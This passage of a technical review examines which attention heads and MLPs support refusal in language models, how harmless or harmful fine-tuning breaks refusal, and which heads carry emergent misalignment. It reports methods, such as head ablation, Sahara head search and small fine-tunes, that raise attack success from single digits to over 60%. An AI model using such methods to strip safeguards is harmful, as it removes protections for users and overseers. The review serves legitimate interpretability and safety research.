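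For each request, Zhou and colleagues gave the head with the highest score uniform attention and then generated an answer. The share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7b-chat answered rose from 4% to 64%, averaged over three sets of requests, after a change to about 0.006% of the model's parameters. In Vicuna, the share rose from 27% to 55%.

The chosen head could differ between requests, so the 64% isn't the effect of a single fixed head. The researchers also disabled each of Llama's 1,024 heads in turn on fixed sets of requests. Most had almost no effect when disabled, and head 26 of layer 2 had the largest. The comparison is strong because it covers every alternative head instead of a random sample. It also suggests that far fewer heads are involved in safety than the roughly 30% estimated above.

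These rates are based on a list of refusal phrases, not on a judgment of whether each answer was harmful. An answer counted as a success for the attacker if it contained none of the phrases and was neither very short nor repetitive. The list includes ordinary words such as "However" and "responsible", so some harmful answers probably counted as refusals. Some harmless answers may also have counted as successes. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) used a safety classifier instead and also found that disabling a few heads was enough to bypass refusals, so the result is less likely to be due to the phrase list. That paper also proposes training that spreads refusal over more heads.

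Zhou and colleagues left the system prompt out of their main experiments because safety instructions in it can produce refusals even in models without safety training. With Llama's official template and system prompt, the model answered none of the harmful requests before they disabled a head and more than 30% afterwards. A baseline map made without a system prompt may therefore overstate how much a deployed model depends on one head.

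### Searching for groups of heads

A head chosen for one request may only reflect that request's wording. To find heads that matter for a whole set $\mathcal{Q}$ of harmful requests, Zhou and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last layer for every request and extracted its $r$ main directions of variation, using singular value decomposition. They did this again with one head disabled and added up the angles between the old and new directions:

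$$\mathrm{Ships}(\mathcal{Q},h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r}\phi_i$$

An angle of 0° means that this part of the representation has not changed, and 90° means that none of it remains in the new directions. Like the score for single requests, the total measures how much the representation changed, but not whether refusal became less likely.

The search method, Sahara, uses these scores to build a group of heads. It tries every head and keeps the one with the highest score, then tries each remaining head together with that one, and continues this way up to about five heads. Finding a group of three takes about 3,000 trials, while testing every possible group of three would take 178 million. But the search can miss heads that back each other up.

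The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b-chat on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Each number is the percentage-point rise in the share of requests the model answers.

| Heads disabled | Same heads for all requests, uniform attention | Same heads for all requests, output near zero | Heads chosen per request, uniform attention | Heads chosen per request, output near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
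| 1 | 58 | −1 | 62 | 3 |
| 2 | 65 | 0 | 46 | 18 |
| 3 | 68 | −1 | 39 | 41 |
| 4 | 62 | 0 | 52 | 45 |
| 5 | 63 | 0 | 52 | 44 |

When the researchers disabled the same heads for every request, making attention uniform had its largest effect with three heads disabled. Disabling too many heads made the model write nonsense, which the researchers counted as safe.

The near-zero results in the third column are harder to explain, because silencing heads should also break refusal if refusal needs their output. The two methods gave top-ten lists with little overlap, so the columns don't compare the same heads. Zhou and colleagues suggest that safety heads extract the harmful content from a prompt, which uniform attention prevents, and that other parts of the model may make up for a silenced head. Uniform attention might instead make an early head add a misleading vector that disturbs the later layers.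 Refusal would then fail because of that vector, and the head's normal output may not be necessary. Scores on five general tests fell only slightly, which makes broad disruption unlikely but doesn't rule out a disturbance specific to refusal. Patching in the same head's output from a matched harmless prompt would be a cleaner test.

### Other models depend less on single heads

Llama-2-7b-chat's dependence on one head does not seem typical. When Frank disabled the leading candidate head in Phi-4-mini, human raters counted 32 refusals in 33 answers, down from 33. Disabling ten heads across several layers reduced the count to 8. In Gemma-2-2B, a similar intervention on groups of heads left 29 of 30 refusals in place. Maskey and colleagues patched single heads at the last token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using donor values from prompts that the model had answered. None of the 15 heads they list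 reversed any of 10 refusals of harmful requests. The sample is small, and counting reversed refusals misses partial effects, but the result gives no sign of a single decisive head.

The layers containing these heads also vary. When researchers disabled heads in Llama-2-7b-chat, the most important one was in layer 2, but early patching experiments had pointed to layers 5 to 10. *When Thinking Backfires* found the most influential refusal heads mostly in the lower layers of a reasoning model. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* found that a small share of heads in reasoning models reduce refusal. A head that reduces refusal after fine-tuning may therefore have done so before, and only a baseline map made with the same method and prompts can show whether it did.

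### Necessary heads may not be where refusal breaks

Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5 both come from the pretrained model Llama-2-7b. Zhou and colleagues found that the two models' top ten safety heads overlapped considerably, whichever method was used to disable the heads. When they replaced Llama-2-7b-chat's attention weights with those of the pretrained model and left its other weights unchanged, it remained almost as safe as before. The attention heads apparently needed little change during chat training, perhaps because they could already pick out the relevant content and other parts of the network learned to turn it into a refusal.

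*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) supports this by the opposite method, transplanting weights from safety-trained models into their counterparts without safety training, in two pairs of models. Refusal transferred mainly with the MLP weights, especially those in layers 8 to 11, and much less with the attention weights. Transplanting more MLP blocks sometimes reduced refusals, so the blocks' effects aren't additive either.

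There is fairly good evidence that some heads are necessary for refusal in some models, at least in the sense that refusal fails when they stop attending normally. This doesn't show that fine-tuning breaks refusal at those heads. Head 26 of layer 2 could attend to "bomb" exactly as before while altered MLPs no longer turn its signal into a refusal. A subtracted map would then make the head look damaged, like head A in the earlier example. Arditi and colleagues cite early evidence that fine-tuning leaves the relevant circuits largely intact, including a case in which researchers could undo training against toxicity by scaling a few MLP weights.

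*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025), a study of how reducing hallucination affects safety, reports that LoRA training lowered the activation of refusal heads and left the contribution of other heads largely unchanged. The comparison does not show whether training changed the refusal heads' weights or only their input.

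## Where does refusal break when a model is fine-tuned?

The available evidence suggests that refusal breaks mainly in the later layers, and more in the MLPs than in the attention heads, but this evidence is weaker than it first appears. The most striking result comes from a preprint by Guo and colleagues on how fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal. A single patch after the last layer restored 96.9% of the lost refusal margin, but that patch would have worked about as well wherever the damage was.

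### One hundred harmless examples

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, using full fine-tuning, LoRA and ASAM. ASAM can change every weight, as full fine-tuning can, but it steers training towards weight settings where small changes have little effect on the loss. Before fine-tuning, the model had an attack success rate of 6.2% and scored 68.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%.

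| Method | Attack success, 100 examples | Attack success, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 59.6% | 35.9% |
| LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |

With 100 examples, full fine-tuning updated the weights only 25 times. Refusal suffered far more than general ability, as the preprint stresses, but a loss of nearly 14 points on MMLU is still large for so little training. After 5,000 examples, the fully fine-tuned model was close to guessing on MMLU. The contrast is clearer in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where full fine-tuning on 100 examples raised attack success from 7.3% to 63.6% and lowered the MMLU score by less than 5 points.

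The LoRA model trained on 100 examples has no lost refusals to locate. The one trained on 5,000 examples has lost many refusals but kept most of its general knowledge, so it would probably be better for mapping the damage to refusal than a fully fine-tuned model. A map of a fully fine-tuned model might also pick up general damage.

The collapse may happen because a few harmless examples push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones. To test this, Guo and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful data, then trained on the 100 that matched least. Attack success still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random 100. A different ranking method gave 66.7%. The choice of examples therefore affects how much refusal the model loses, but ordinary examples can cause most of the loss.

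To locate the damage, the researchers used a Llama variant that they had first given extra safety training on 10,000 harmful requests. It answered none of the test requests before fine-tuning and 59.6% of them after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. Below, "the original model" means this variant before the Alpaca fine-tuning. Its refusals come partly from the extra safety training, so the stock Llama model may lose refusals somewhat differently.

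### Curvature in the last MLP

Curvature describes how strongly a small change to the weights would alter the model's refusals. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta$ for the model's predictions on harmful prompts, then for a small change $\Delta\theta$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta}\,\big\|\,p_{\theta+\Delta\theta}\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. Its largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ gives the worst case, since a step of length $\alpha$ in the most sensitive direction changes the predictions by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\alpha^2$. Guo and colleagues estimated $F$ separately for each weight matrix:

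$$\hat{F} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, g_i^{\top}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to a refusal of harmful request $i$.

After fine-tuning, the curvature $\lambda$ fell in the middle layers but was 11.2 times as high as before in the last layer's down projection, the matrix through which the MLP writes to the residual stream. As a control, they trained another model on science questions, fine-tuned it on the same kind of harmless data, and measured the curvature for correct answers instead of refusals. In the last layer, it was only 1.2 times as high as before. They conclude that refusal depends on a route through the late MLPs that harmless fine-tuning easily disturbs.

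High curvature can't easily explain why the first 100 examples did so much damage, because the model was in a flat region when the harmless fine-tuning began. The extra safety training had reduced the curvature by a factor of about 100 in most layers. The researchers measured the high curvature after the harmless fine-tuning, so it may explain why further training would do more damage.

The estimate also rises when a model becomes less confident in its refusals. For a single token with probability $p$, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to that token's logit is $1-p$, and the estimate grows with the square of the gradient. If $p$ falls from 99% to 96.7%, $1-p$ rises from 0.01 to 0.033 and its square rises about 11 times. A small loss of confidence could therefore produce a figure like 11.2 without any special fragility. But lower confidence should raise the curvature in every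 layer, other things being equal, so the contrast between the last layer and the middle ones is better evidence of a late change than the figure itself.

ASAM allows a more direct test because it is designed to keep curvature low during training. If high curvature were the main cause of the collapse, ASAM should protect the model well. In the stock Llama model, ASAM reduced attack success after 100 examples only from 75.4% to 63.3%, while LoRA reduced it to 2.4%. In Qwen, ASAM reduced it from 63.6% to 32.7%, while LoRA reduced it to 4.5%. Restricting how the weights can change seems to matter more than keeping curvature low.

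### Does the refusal signal survive?

The next measurement uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer, as if that layer were the last, to get a refusal margin for every layer. In the original model, the refusal tokens gain strength through the late layers and overtake the compliance tokens near the output. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal logit still rises through the middle and late layers, but the compliance logit rises earlier and goes higher, so the average margin never becomes positive. Guo and colleagues infer that fine-tuning overrides the refusal signal without erasing it.

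This method reads out the residual stream, as a probe does, and does not measure an indirect effect. It shows what the model's last steps would output if applied directly to each intermediate state, but later layers may use that state quite differently.

A simpler possible explanation for the surviving refusal logit is that much of the signal could come from prompts the model still answers safely. The curves average over all the harmful prompts, and the fine-tuned model still gave a safe answer to about 40% of the test requests. Separate curves for refused and answered prompts would show whether the signal remains when refusal fails. Comparing against matched harmless prompts would also help, since the logits of common refusal openings such as "I" might rise in the late layers whatever the request.

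### Why the final-layer patch had to work

The 96.9% comes from cross-model patching. Guo and colleagues copied the whole residual stream after one layer from the original model into the fine-tuned one, but only at the position that produces the first token of the answer. The restoration score increased with depth and was highest after the last layer. Patching from the fine-tuned model into the original after the last layer turned the original's positive margin negative. They conclude that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the lost refusals.

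The architecture gives a strong reason to doubt that conclusion. After the last layer, only the final normalisation $N$ and the unembedding matrix $W$ remain, so the logits at this position depend on nothing except the stream $h$ that reaches them. With $O$ for the original model and $F$ for the fine-tuned one, the patched model computes

$$W_F\,N_F(h_O)$$

while the original model computes

$$W_O\,N_O(h_O)$$

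If fine-tuning left $N$ and $W$ unchanged, the two expressions are identical and the patch restores 100% of the margin. This is true whether the damage was in the last MLP, in one head in layer 2, or in every layer, because $h_O$ contains everything the original model's layers added. Full fine-tuning can also change $N$ and $W$, which probably explains most of the missing 3.1%.

The last patch does little to distinguish between two hypothetical 32-layer models, one in which fine-tuning damaged only the last MLP and another in which every layer contributes an equal share of the damage.

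| Damage | Patch after layer 8 | After layer 16 | After layer 24 | After layer 28 | After layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last MLP only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Equal shares in all layers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 88% | 100% |

Only the patches after earlier layers distinguish the two cases. The preprint describes an effect that grows with depth and becomes dominant at the end, a pattern between those in the two rows. A steep rise at the end would favour a late fault, but it could also occur because the patch covers only one token position. If fine-tuning also changed the stream at the word "bomb", heads in later layers can carry that change back to the last position after the patch. A patch in the middle of the network would then have little effect even if the damage began in the early layers.

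Patching single components could distinguish these cases, but the preprint reports no such experiments. The most direct test would be to restore the last MLP's original weights in the fine-tuned model and change nothing else. If most of the margin returned, the fault would be localized in that MLP. If the margin hardly changed, the MLP's weights could not account for the loss on their own. Copying only the MLP's output would be less conclusive, because that output also depends on earlier layers.

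### Ten examples undo the damage

Guo and colleagues restored refusal with a small number of safety examples. In both the Llama and the Qwen models, ten brought attack success back to 0% after the 100-example fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

Starting each answer with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry" also recovered many refusals without any training. This reduced attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama variant trained on 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another variant trained on only 256. A fixed phrase adds no information about which requests are harmful, so the fine-tuned models had evidently kept much of their ability to continue a refusal once it had begun.

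The ten examples are harder to interpret because they might reconnect an existing ability to recognise harm or simply teach the model to refuse more often. The researchers checked general knowledge and reading comprehension afterwards, but those tests don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. Even a fast and complete recovery wouldn't show where the damage was, because the new training can compensate for damage in one part of the model by changing another.

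### Different training breaks different stages

An older study suggests that the location depends on the training data. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat separately on two sets of ten examples. One set paired harmful requests with answers that complied. The other gave the model a new identity and taught it to begin its answers by introducing itself. Both attacks raised the average harmfulness of the model's answers from nearly 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale.

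The researchers divided refusal into recognising the harmful request, starting with a refusal, and completing the answer without harmful content. To test recognition, they used probes to find the direction at each layer that separated harmful from harmless prompts in the original model, then checked whether it still worked after each attack. After the identity attack, it worked about as well as before. After training on harmful answers, it still worked in the middle layers, but its accuracy fell sharply above layer 19. The signal may have disappeared in those layers or moved to a direction the old probe could not detect.

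Leong and colleagues studied the start of the answer by applying the logit lens to the output of each attention block and MLP. The last MLP contributed most to the change in the first token after both attacks. It mainly raised the logits of words that begin a helpful answer, such as "Here" and "To", and had less effect on refusal words. Attention blocks above layer 23 also raised the logits of helpful openings. The attacks differed mainly in the MLPs of layers 18 to 23, which lowered the logits of refusal words after the training on harmful answers but not after the identity attack.

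This fits Guo and colleagues' experiment, in which compliance overtook refusal, and is more specific because it separates attention from the MLPs. But the numbers are direct contributions to the logits. The last MLP's input depends on every earlier layer, so the MLP could favour "Here" without any change to its own weights. Leong and colleagues did use activation patching, but only between harmful and harmless prompts, to trace how information about harm travels to the end of the prompt. They didn't patch components between the original model and the attacked ones.

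The two studies found different results when a refusal had already begun. When Leong and colleagues supplied the opening of a refusal, the attacked models often went on to give harmful content anyway. Even 50 tokens of refusal reduced the number of unsafe answers only by about half. Guo and colleagues' fixed phrase was far shorter but removed most of the unsafe answers. The studies used different models and judges, but the training data probably matter too. A model trained on Alpaca learns to start with a helpful answer, while one trained on harmful examples also learns what to write next. The refusal margin covers only the first token, so it could describe much of the damage from harmless data but miss an important part of the damage from an attack.

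### How models acquire refusal

Unlike the studies above, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) measured the indirect effects of individual heads and MLPs, but it examined how models acquire refusal, not how they lose it. The researchers trained pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways on a mix of harmless and harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used the desired answers. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning (Ra-SFT) added a written justification before each answer. ORPO, a form of preference training, used pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

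For each trained model, values from the harmless run were copied into the harmful run for 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. A positive effect means the patch weakens refusal, so the component supports refusal. A negative effect means the component works against it. An effect of 1 would close the whole gap between the two runs. The results for Llama follow, with attack success measured on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. The pretrained model's attack success rate was 65.5%.

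| Training | Effect of head 25 in layer 30 | Main effect reported | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −0.33 | The same head | 34.3% |
| Ra-SFT | −0.20 | MLP of layer 31, +0.90 | 6.7% |
| ORPO | −0.15 | Spread over several MLPs | 1.2% |

Head 25 works against refusal under all three kinds of training, and the MLP supports it. The kind of training changes which of the two has the larger effect, but this doesn't mean that refusal moves from a head to an MLP. Because each model acquired refusal starting from a pretrained model, the table also doesn't show how fine-tuning the finished model on Alpaca would affect either component.

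In Qwen3-8B, MLPs had the largest effects under all three kinds of training, but in Gemma-2-9B, SFT and ORPO gave every component in the search a similar positive effect, between 0.24 and 0.47. Steering a single head made little difference in the Gemma SFT model, as one would expect if other components could compensate.

To save computation, Nguyen and colleagues narrowed their search by first patching the whole residual stream at each layer and keeping the five layers with the largest effects, which were mostly late. This step probably favours late layers, since the stream contains more of the final answer there. It would have left out, for instance, the MLPs of layers 8 to 11, which were mainly responsible for transferring refusal in *Localizing Safety Alignment*. Within the five layers, they used attribution patching, which estimates each head's effect, to choose heads for exact patching.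 For many components, the estimated and exact effects had opposite signs, so the selection may have missed some important heads.

The rankings also depended on the prompts. When the researchers resampled the 256 pairs, the rank correlation was 0.81 for the Llama model with reasoning but only 0.39 for Gemma with ORPO. Between two runs of the same Gemma checkpoint under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. Small differences between two models' maps could easily be noise.

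### Heads and MLPs in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so refusal can also fail during this reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* uses a probe to estimate, at every token of the chain of thought, how likely the model is to refuse. In poorly aligned models, this estimate rises as the model reasons about a harmful request and stays high, then drops abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer.

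The drop occurs at template tokens that are the same for every request, but only when the request is harmful. It must therefore depend on information from earlier in the text, and only attention heads can carry that information to the template, which is a good reason to examine them. An MLP at the same position might still turn the information into compliance, and the paper lists MLPs among the parts it leaves underexplored.

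The researchers used the paper's heatmap of probe scores to select the heads that push most strongly away from refusal, with a threshold of 3%. When they set the outputs of these heads to zero, attack success fell below 10%. Two of the models, distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, had started at about 32% on one set of direct harmful requests. Because the researchers ablated the heads as a group, the result does not give the indirect effect of any single head.

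The ablation is still good evidence that these heads together can prevent a refusal. But the main experiment only compares groups of different sizes. It doesn't compare a selected group with a matched random set, or one model before and after the training that made it unsafe. The heads might have suppressed refusal in the original model too, where other components could have outweighed them.

As in Guo and colleagues' experiment, a small amount of data was enough for a repair. Fine-tuning on the 700 requests with the largest drop, out of about 40,000, reduced attack success to 5% and 3% in the two distilled models, compared with 2.5% and 1% for the full dataset.

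*When Thinking Backfires* examines both heads and MLPs, but with different methods. In Qwen3-4B, ablating its candidate refusal heads lowered a refusal probe's score more than ablating random heads did. The comparison with random heads is a strength of the study, but the researchers measured its effect on the probe's score, not on the model's answers.

According to the paper, the same heads still shifted their attention as before after the model was fine-tuned on a reasoning task, although the internal states for refusing and complying had become harder to tell apart. If so, this suggests that the heads still attended to the right place and that something else had changed, perhaps the information they copied or the way the MLPs used it.

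The researchers looked for the damage from training in the MLPs. Fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 5.3 percentage points. Training the model only to copy the same texts left the rate almost unchanged, so the mathematical wording alone was not the cause. The researchers then identified the MLP neurons that became most active when they reworded a harmful request to make the model refuse it. Zeroing these neurons raised the rate of harmful answers by 13.3 points on average, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.2 points.

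This ablation shows that refusal depends on those neurons, but not that fine-tuning damages them. For the damage itself, *When Thinking Backfires* relies on a correlation. The researchers combined the neurons' loss of activity on harmful requests, $\delta^-$, with their gain on mathematical problems, $\delta^+$, into one score:

$$\frac{2\,\delta^{-}\delta^{+}}{\delta^{-}+\delta^{+}}$$

The score is high only if both changes are large. During training, it rose with the rate of harmful answers. The correlation averaged 0.65 across four models, compared with 0.06 for random neurons, and ranged from 0.30 in Phi-3.5-Mini to 0.89 in Qwen3-4B, where it was calculated from eight checkpoints. Zeroing the selected neurons lowered mathematical accuracy by 18.2 points, more than twice the drop for random ones, so they are not specific to safety. Because the researchers looked for training damage mainly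 in the MLPs, their results can't show whether the attention heads were damaged less.

### What a map of heads would leave out

Suppose fine-tuning changed only the weights of the last MLP. Every head comes before that MLP, so on the same prompt every head would produce the same output in both models. Swapping any head's output between the models would change nothing. The restoration and transfer maps for Llama-3.1-8B would each be blank in all 1,024 cells, even if the fine-tuned model had stopped refusing altogether.

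The subtracted map might instead be bright at healthy heads whose signal no longer leads to a refusal, like head A in the earlier example. If the fault were in an earlier MLP, the restoration and transfer maps could show it only through later-layer heads that pass on the damage.

The heatmap should therefore include separate cells for the MLPs. A full test would compare the original and fine-tuned models on the same harmful prompts, patch every head and every MLP between them in both directions, and compare the strongest group with matched random sets. None of the five studies does all of this.

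| Study | Measure | Components | Original and fine-tuned model compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Curvature, logit lens, cross-model patching | Weight matrices and the whole residual stream | Yes |
| Leong and colleagues | Probes and direct contributions | Residual stream, attention blocks, MLPs | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Indirect effects between prompts | MLPs and selected heads in five layers | Not in the patching |
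| *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* | Probe scores, group ablation | Heads | No |
| *When Thinking Backfires* | Ablation, changes in activity | Selected heads and MLP neurons | Mainly for the MLPs |

It isn't clear whether anyone else has published a full head map of lost refusals with matched random controls. If no one has, computing time is unlikely to be the reason. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs, so patching each one separately on 50 prompts in two directions takes 105,600 runs, or about an hour and a half at 20 runs a second. Testing 99 random control groups on the same prompts in one direction would add about four minutes.

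## Which heads carry emergent misalignment?

In at least two experiments on emergent misalignment, restoring the original outputs of a small group of heads in the middle of the network removed much of the harm from the fine-tuned model's written answers. Researchers chose these heads by patching each one individually between the original and fine-tuned models and picking those with the strongest effects. The evidence is thin, because one experiment comes from a preprint by Haseeb and Tahir with nine test prompts, and the other comes from an exploratory forum post from August 2026 by a single author who used one random seed and an LLM judge.

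### The same heads in three models

Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers of 16 heads, separately on each of their medical, financial and sports datasets. On 168 prompts outside the training topics, the three models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 for alignment and, to exclude nonsense, at least 70 for coherence.

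The output measure is a direction in the residual stream. Haseeb and Tahir used 50 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. At each layer $l$ they averaged the stream over the tokens of each answer and took the mean difference:

$$v_l = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\left(\bar{h}^{\,\text{misaligned}}_{i,l} - \bar{h}^{\,\text{aligned}}_{i,l}\right)$$

They then ran each prompt through both models and copied one head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original at every prompt token. The head's score is the resulting change in the cosine similarity between $v_{23}$ and the stream after layer 23, at the last prompt token:

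$$R(H) = \cos\!\big(h_{O\leftarrow F_H},\, v_{23}\big) - \cos\!\big(h_O,\, v_{23}\big)$$

This gives a transfer map that uses a direction instead of the refusal margin. They chose layer 23 because the original and fine-tuned models differed clearly there in all three cases, and ranked the 368 heads in earlier layers. The table lists the five strongest heads with their layer and head numbers, both counted from zero.

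| Training data | Five strongest heads |
|---|---|
| Medical | 21.4, 21.1, 20.8, 17.3, 18.3 |
| Financial | 21.1, 21.4, 19.13, 18.3, 22.3 |
| Sports | 21.1, 21.4, 18.3, 18.0, 21.3 |

Heads 21.1, 21.4 and 18.3 appear in all three lists. If each list were a random draw from the 368 heads, the expected number of heads common to all three would be less than 0.001, so the overlap is not luck. But the three models are not independent. They share an original model, a training recipe and an optimiser seed, and all three directions come from the same 50 pairs of answers.

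The measurement may also favour heads just before layer 23, because few later layers can cancel what those heads add. Heads 1, 3 and 4 of layer 21 also belong to the same group of eight heads that share one set of keys and values, so a single change to the shared weights could have made all three cells bright.

On ten validation prompts, copying all five selected heads into the original model at once closed 22% of the gap along the direction for the medical model, 48% for the financial model and 52% for the sports model. One matched random set of heads per model closed 3 to 5%. If the effects are additive, a selected head accounts for about 4 to 10% of the gap on average.

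### What replacing five heads does to the answers

For the main test, Haseeb and Tahir patched in the other direction. While the fine-tuned model wrote its answer, they ran the original model on the same text and replaced the outputs of the fine-tuned model's five heads with the original's at every token. They collected 16 answers to each of nine prompts in each condition and compared the five heads with ten matched random sets.

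| Share of misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five selected heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The replacement removed about three quarters of the misaligned answers in the financial and sports models but only two fifths in the medical one. In each model, replacing the selected heads removed more misaligned answers than replacing any of the ten random sets. A group of heads with no special role would beat all ten about one time in eleven, so the agreement across three models is stronger evidence than any one comparison. The medical result is the least certain, with an advantage over random replacement of 10.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.7 to 20.2).

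The number of coherent answers rose slightly in all three models, so the patch did not work by garbling the text. Scores on 30 easy mathematics questions changed by at most one right answer. In a fourth model, fine-tuned on good medical advice, replacing the five medical heads hardly changed the model's preference between aligned and misaligned answers. These checks are too small to rule out other side effects.

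With only nine prompts, the intervals are wide. The 38.2-point fall in the financial model, for example, could plausibly be anything from 25.7 to 50.0 points. The nine prompts also provoked more misaligned answers than the 168 broader ones, so the effect on ordinary prompts may be different.

Another limitation is that the medical model wrote both the aligned and the misaligned answer in every pair, so the direction may partly reflect that model's style or subject matter. This bias should help the medical map most, but the medical model had the weakest result, so the bias probably doesn't explain the main finding. Answer pairs written by other models would test this.

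Between 11% and 23% of the answers were still misaligned after the replacement. The remaining misalignment could come from heads ranked below the top five, from the 208 unranked heads in layers 23 to 35, or from the MLPs. Haseeb and Tahir's LoRA additions also covered the MLP matrices, but their heatmap does not include MLPs.

A second measure suggests that the five heads account for less of the change than the written answers imply. For each prompt, Haseeb and Tahir compared the average log-probability per token of the misaligned answer with that of the aligned one. Fine-tuning raised the preference for the misaligned answer by 0.29 to 0.30 on the validation prompts. Zeroing the five heads' outputs lowered it by 0.066, 0.148 and 0.110 for the medical, financial and sports models, or 23%, 50% and 38% of the rise. The comparison with the main test is rough because the prompts and the type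 of patch differ. But the results are consistent with a threshold, where a moderate change in preference is enough to flip most answers.

### Are the shared heads interchangeable?

Heads in the same place need not do the same thing. To test this, Haseeb and Tahir took the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model, $A$, and put them into another, $M$. With $S$ for the preference for the misaligned answer, they computed

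$$\frac{S_{A\to M} - S_{O\to M}}{S_M - S_{O\to M}}$$

where $S_M$ is the preference of the unpatched model and $S_{O\to M}$ its preference with the original model's head outputs. A ratio of 1 means that the borrowed outputs have the same effect as the model's own.

The averages ranged from 0.59, for medical outputs in the financial model, to 1.19, for sports outputs in the medical model. Values for single prompts ranged from 0.02 to 2.73, partly because the denominators are small. On one of the nine prompts, restoring the original outputs made the misaligned answer more likely in all three models.

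The heads seem at least partly interchangeable, though the similarity may be in their input from earlier layers rather than in their weights. The test also compares fixed answers, so it does not show whether the substituted outputs would make a model write misaligned text.

### Seventeen heads and no MLPs

The forum post reports a search over both the attention heads and the MLPs of a larger model. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a LoRA fine-tune on bad medical advice, came from an existing collection of misaligned models. Dividing the 18,944 neurons of each layer's MLP into eight slices gave 224 slices, which together with the 784 heads made 1,008 units.

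The author ranked the units by how much fine-tuning had changed their weights and kept the top 200. They then patched each of these from the original model into the fine-tuned one and measured the margin of the safe answer over the unsafe one on multiple-choice medical questions. Most units had almost no effect alone, and the author kept only the clear outliers. They also tested units on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, to catch any that damaged general ability. Finally, they added the remaining units one at a time, keeping each only if the medical score improved and the science score stayed within a limit.

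The search ended with 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19, and no MLP slices. An LLM judge then rated answers to 36 new medical questions, with the method that produced each answer hidden.

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 original heads pasted in | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
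| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| System prompt asking for caution | 10 | 3 | 23 |

The repair raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 27 out of 36, an increase far too large to be chance. But 36 questions are too few to distinguish 27 from the original model's 30, or to show clearly that the repair works better than putting three examples in the prompt, which gave 23. The two methods differ more in unsafe answers, with one after the repair and nine with the prompt examples.

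This experiment covers a narrower harm than Haseeb and Tahir's. The model was trained on bad medical advice and tested on medical questions, so the result concerns the behaviour it was directly trained on. Whether the same 17 heads also carry the spread of that behaviour to other subjects is untested.

The multiple-choice scores raise a further doubt. Patching the 17 heads raised the medical margin by 8.0 logits and the science margin by 4.3, compared with 1.5 and 0.2 for 17 random units. Accuracy on the science questions was 100% throughout. If the heads carried only bad medical advice, the science margin should not have changed. Perhaps training on wrong medical answers had weakened the model's preference for right answers in general, and the patch restored it. The author reasonably concludes that this score can't show how much of the medical gain is a specific repair. The written answers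 don't resolve this, because the judge was never given answers produced by patching a random group of heads.

The author then repeated the search on a bad-medical-advice version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from the same collection. At first the repair hardly worked, because the limit on the science score suited Qwen but made the search reject nearly every unit in Llama. After trying 13 settings, the author found 14 units whose repair raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original Llama. On the same questions, the patched Qwen scored 25 and the original Qwen 22, so differences of about three answers are probably noise. The Llama result supports the method, but a single search with the Qwen settings would have looked like a failure.

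### Damage in an MLP, repair at a head

The post's description of the fine-tuning, as written, conflicts with its finding of 17 heads. According to the post, these models come from a LoRA on the MLPs' down projection alone. Fine-tuning would then have changed no head's weights, and all 784 heads would tie at zero in the ranking by weight change. The 200 units that passed the first step would almost certainly be MLP slices, so the search could not have ended with 17 heads.

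The most likely explanation is that the adapter also changed the attention matrices. Loos and Eberle trained their models with the recipe published for this family of misaligned models, and they describe it as a rank-32 adapter on all linear modules. The adapter's configuration file lists the matrices it changes, so this is easy to check.

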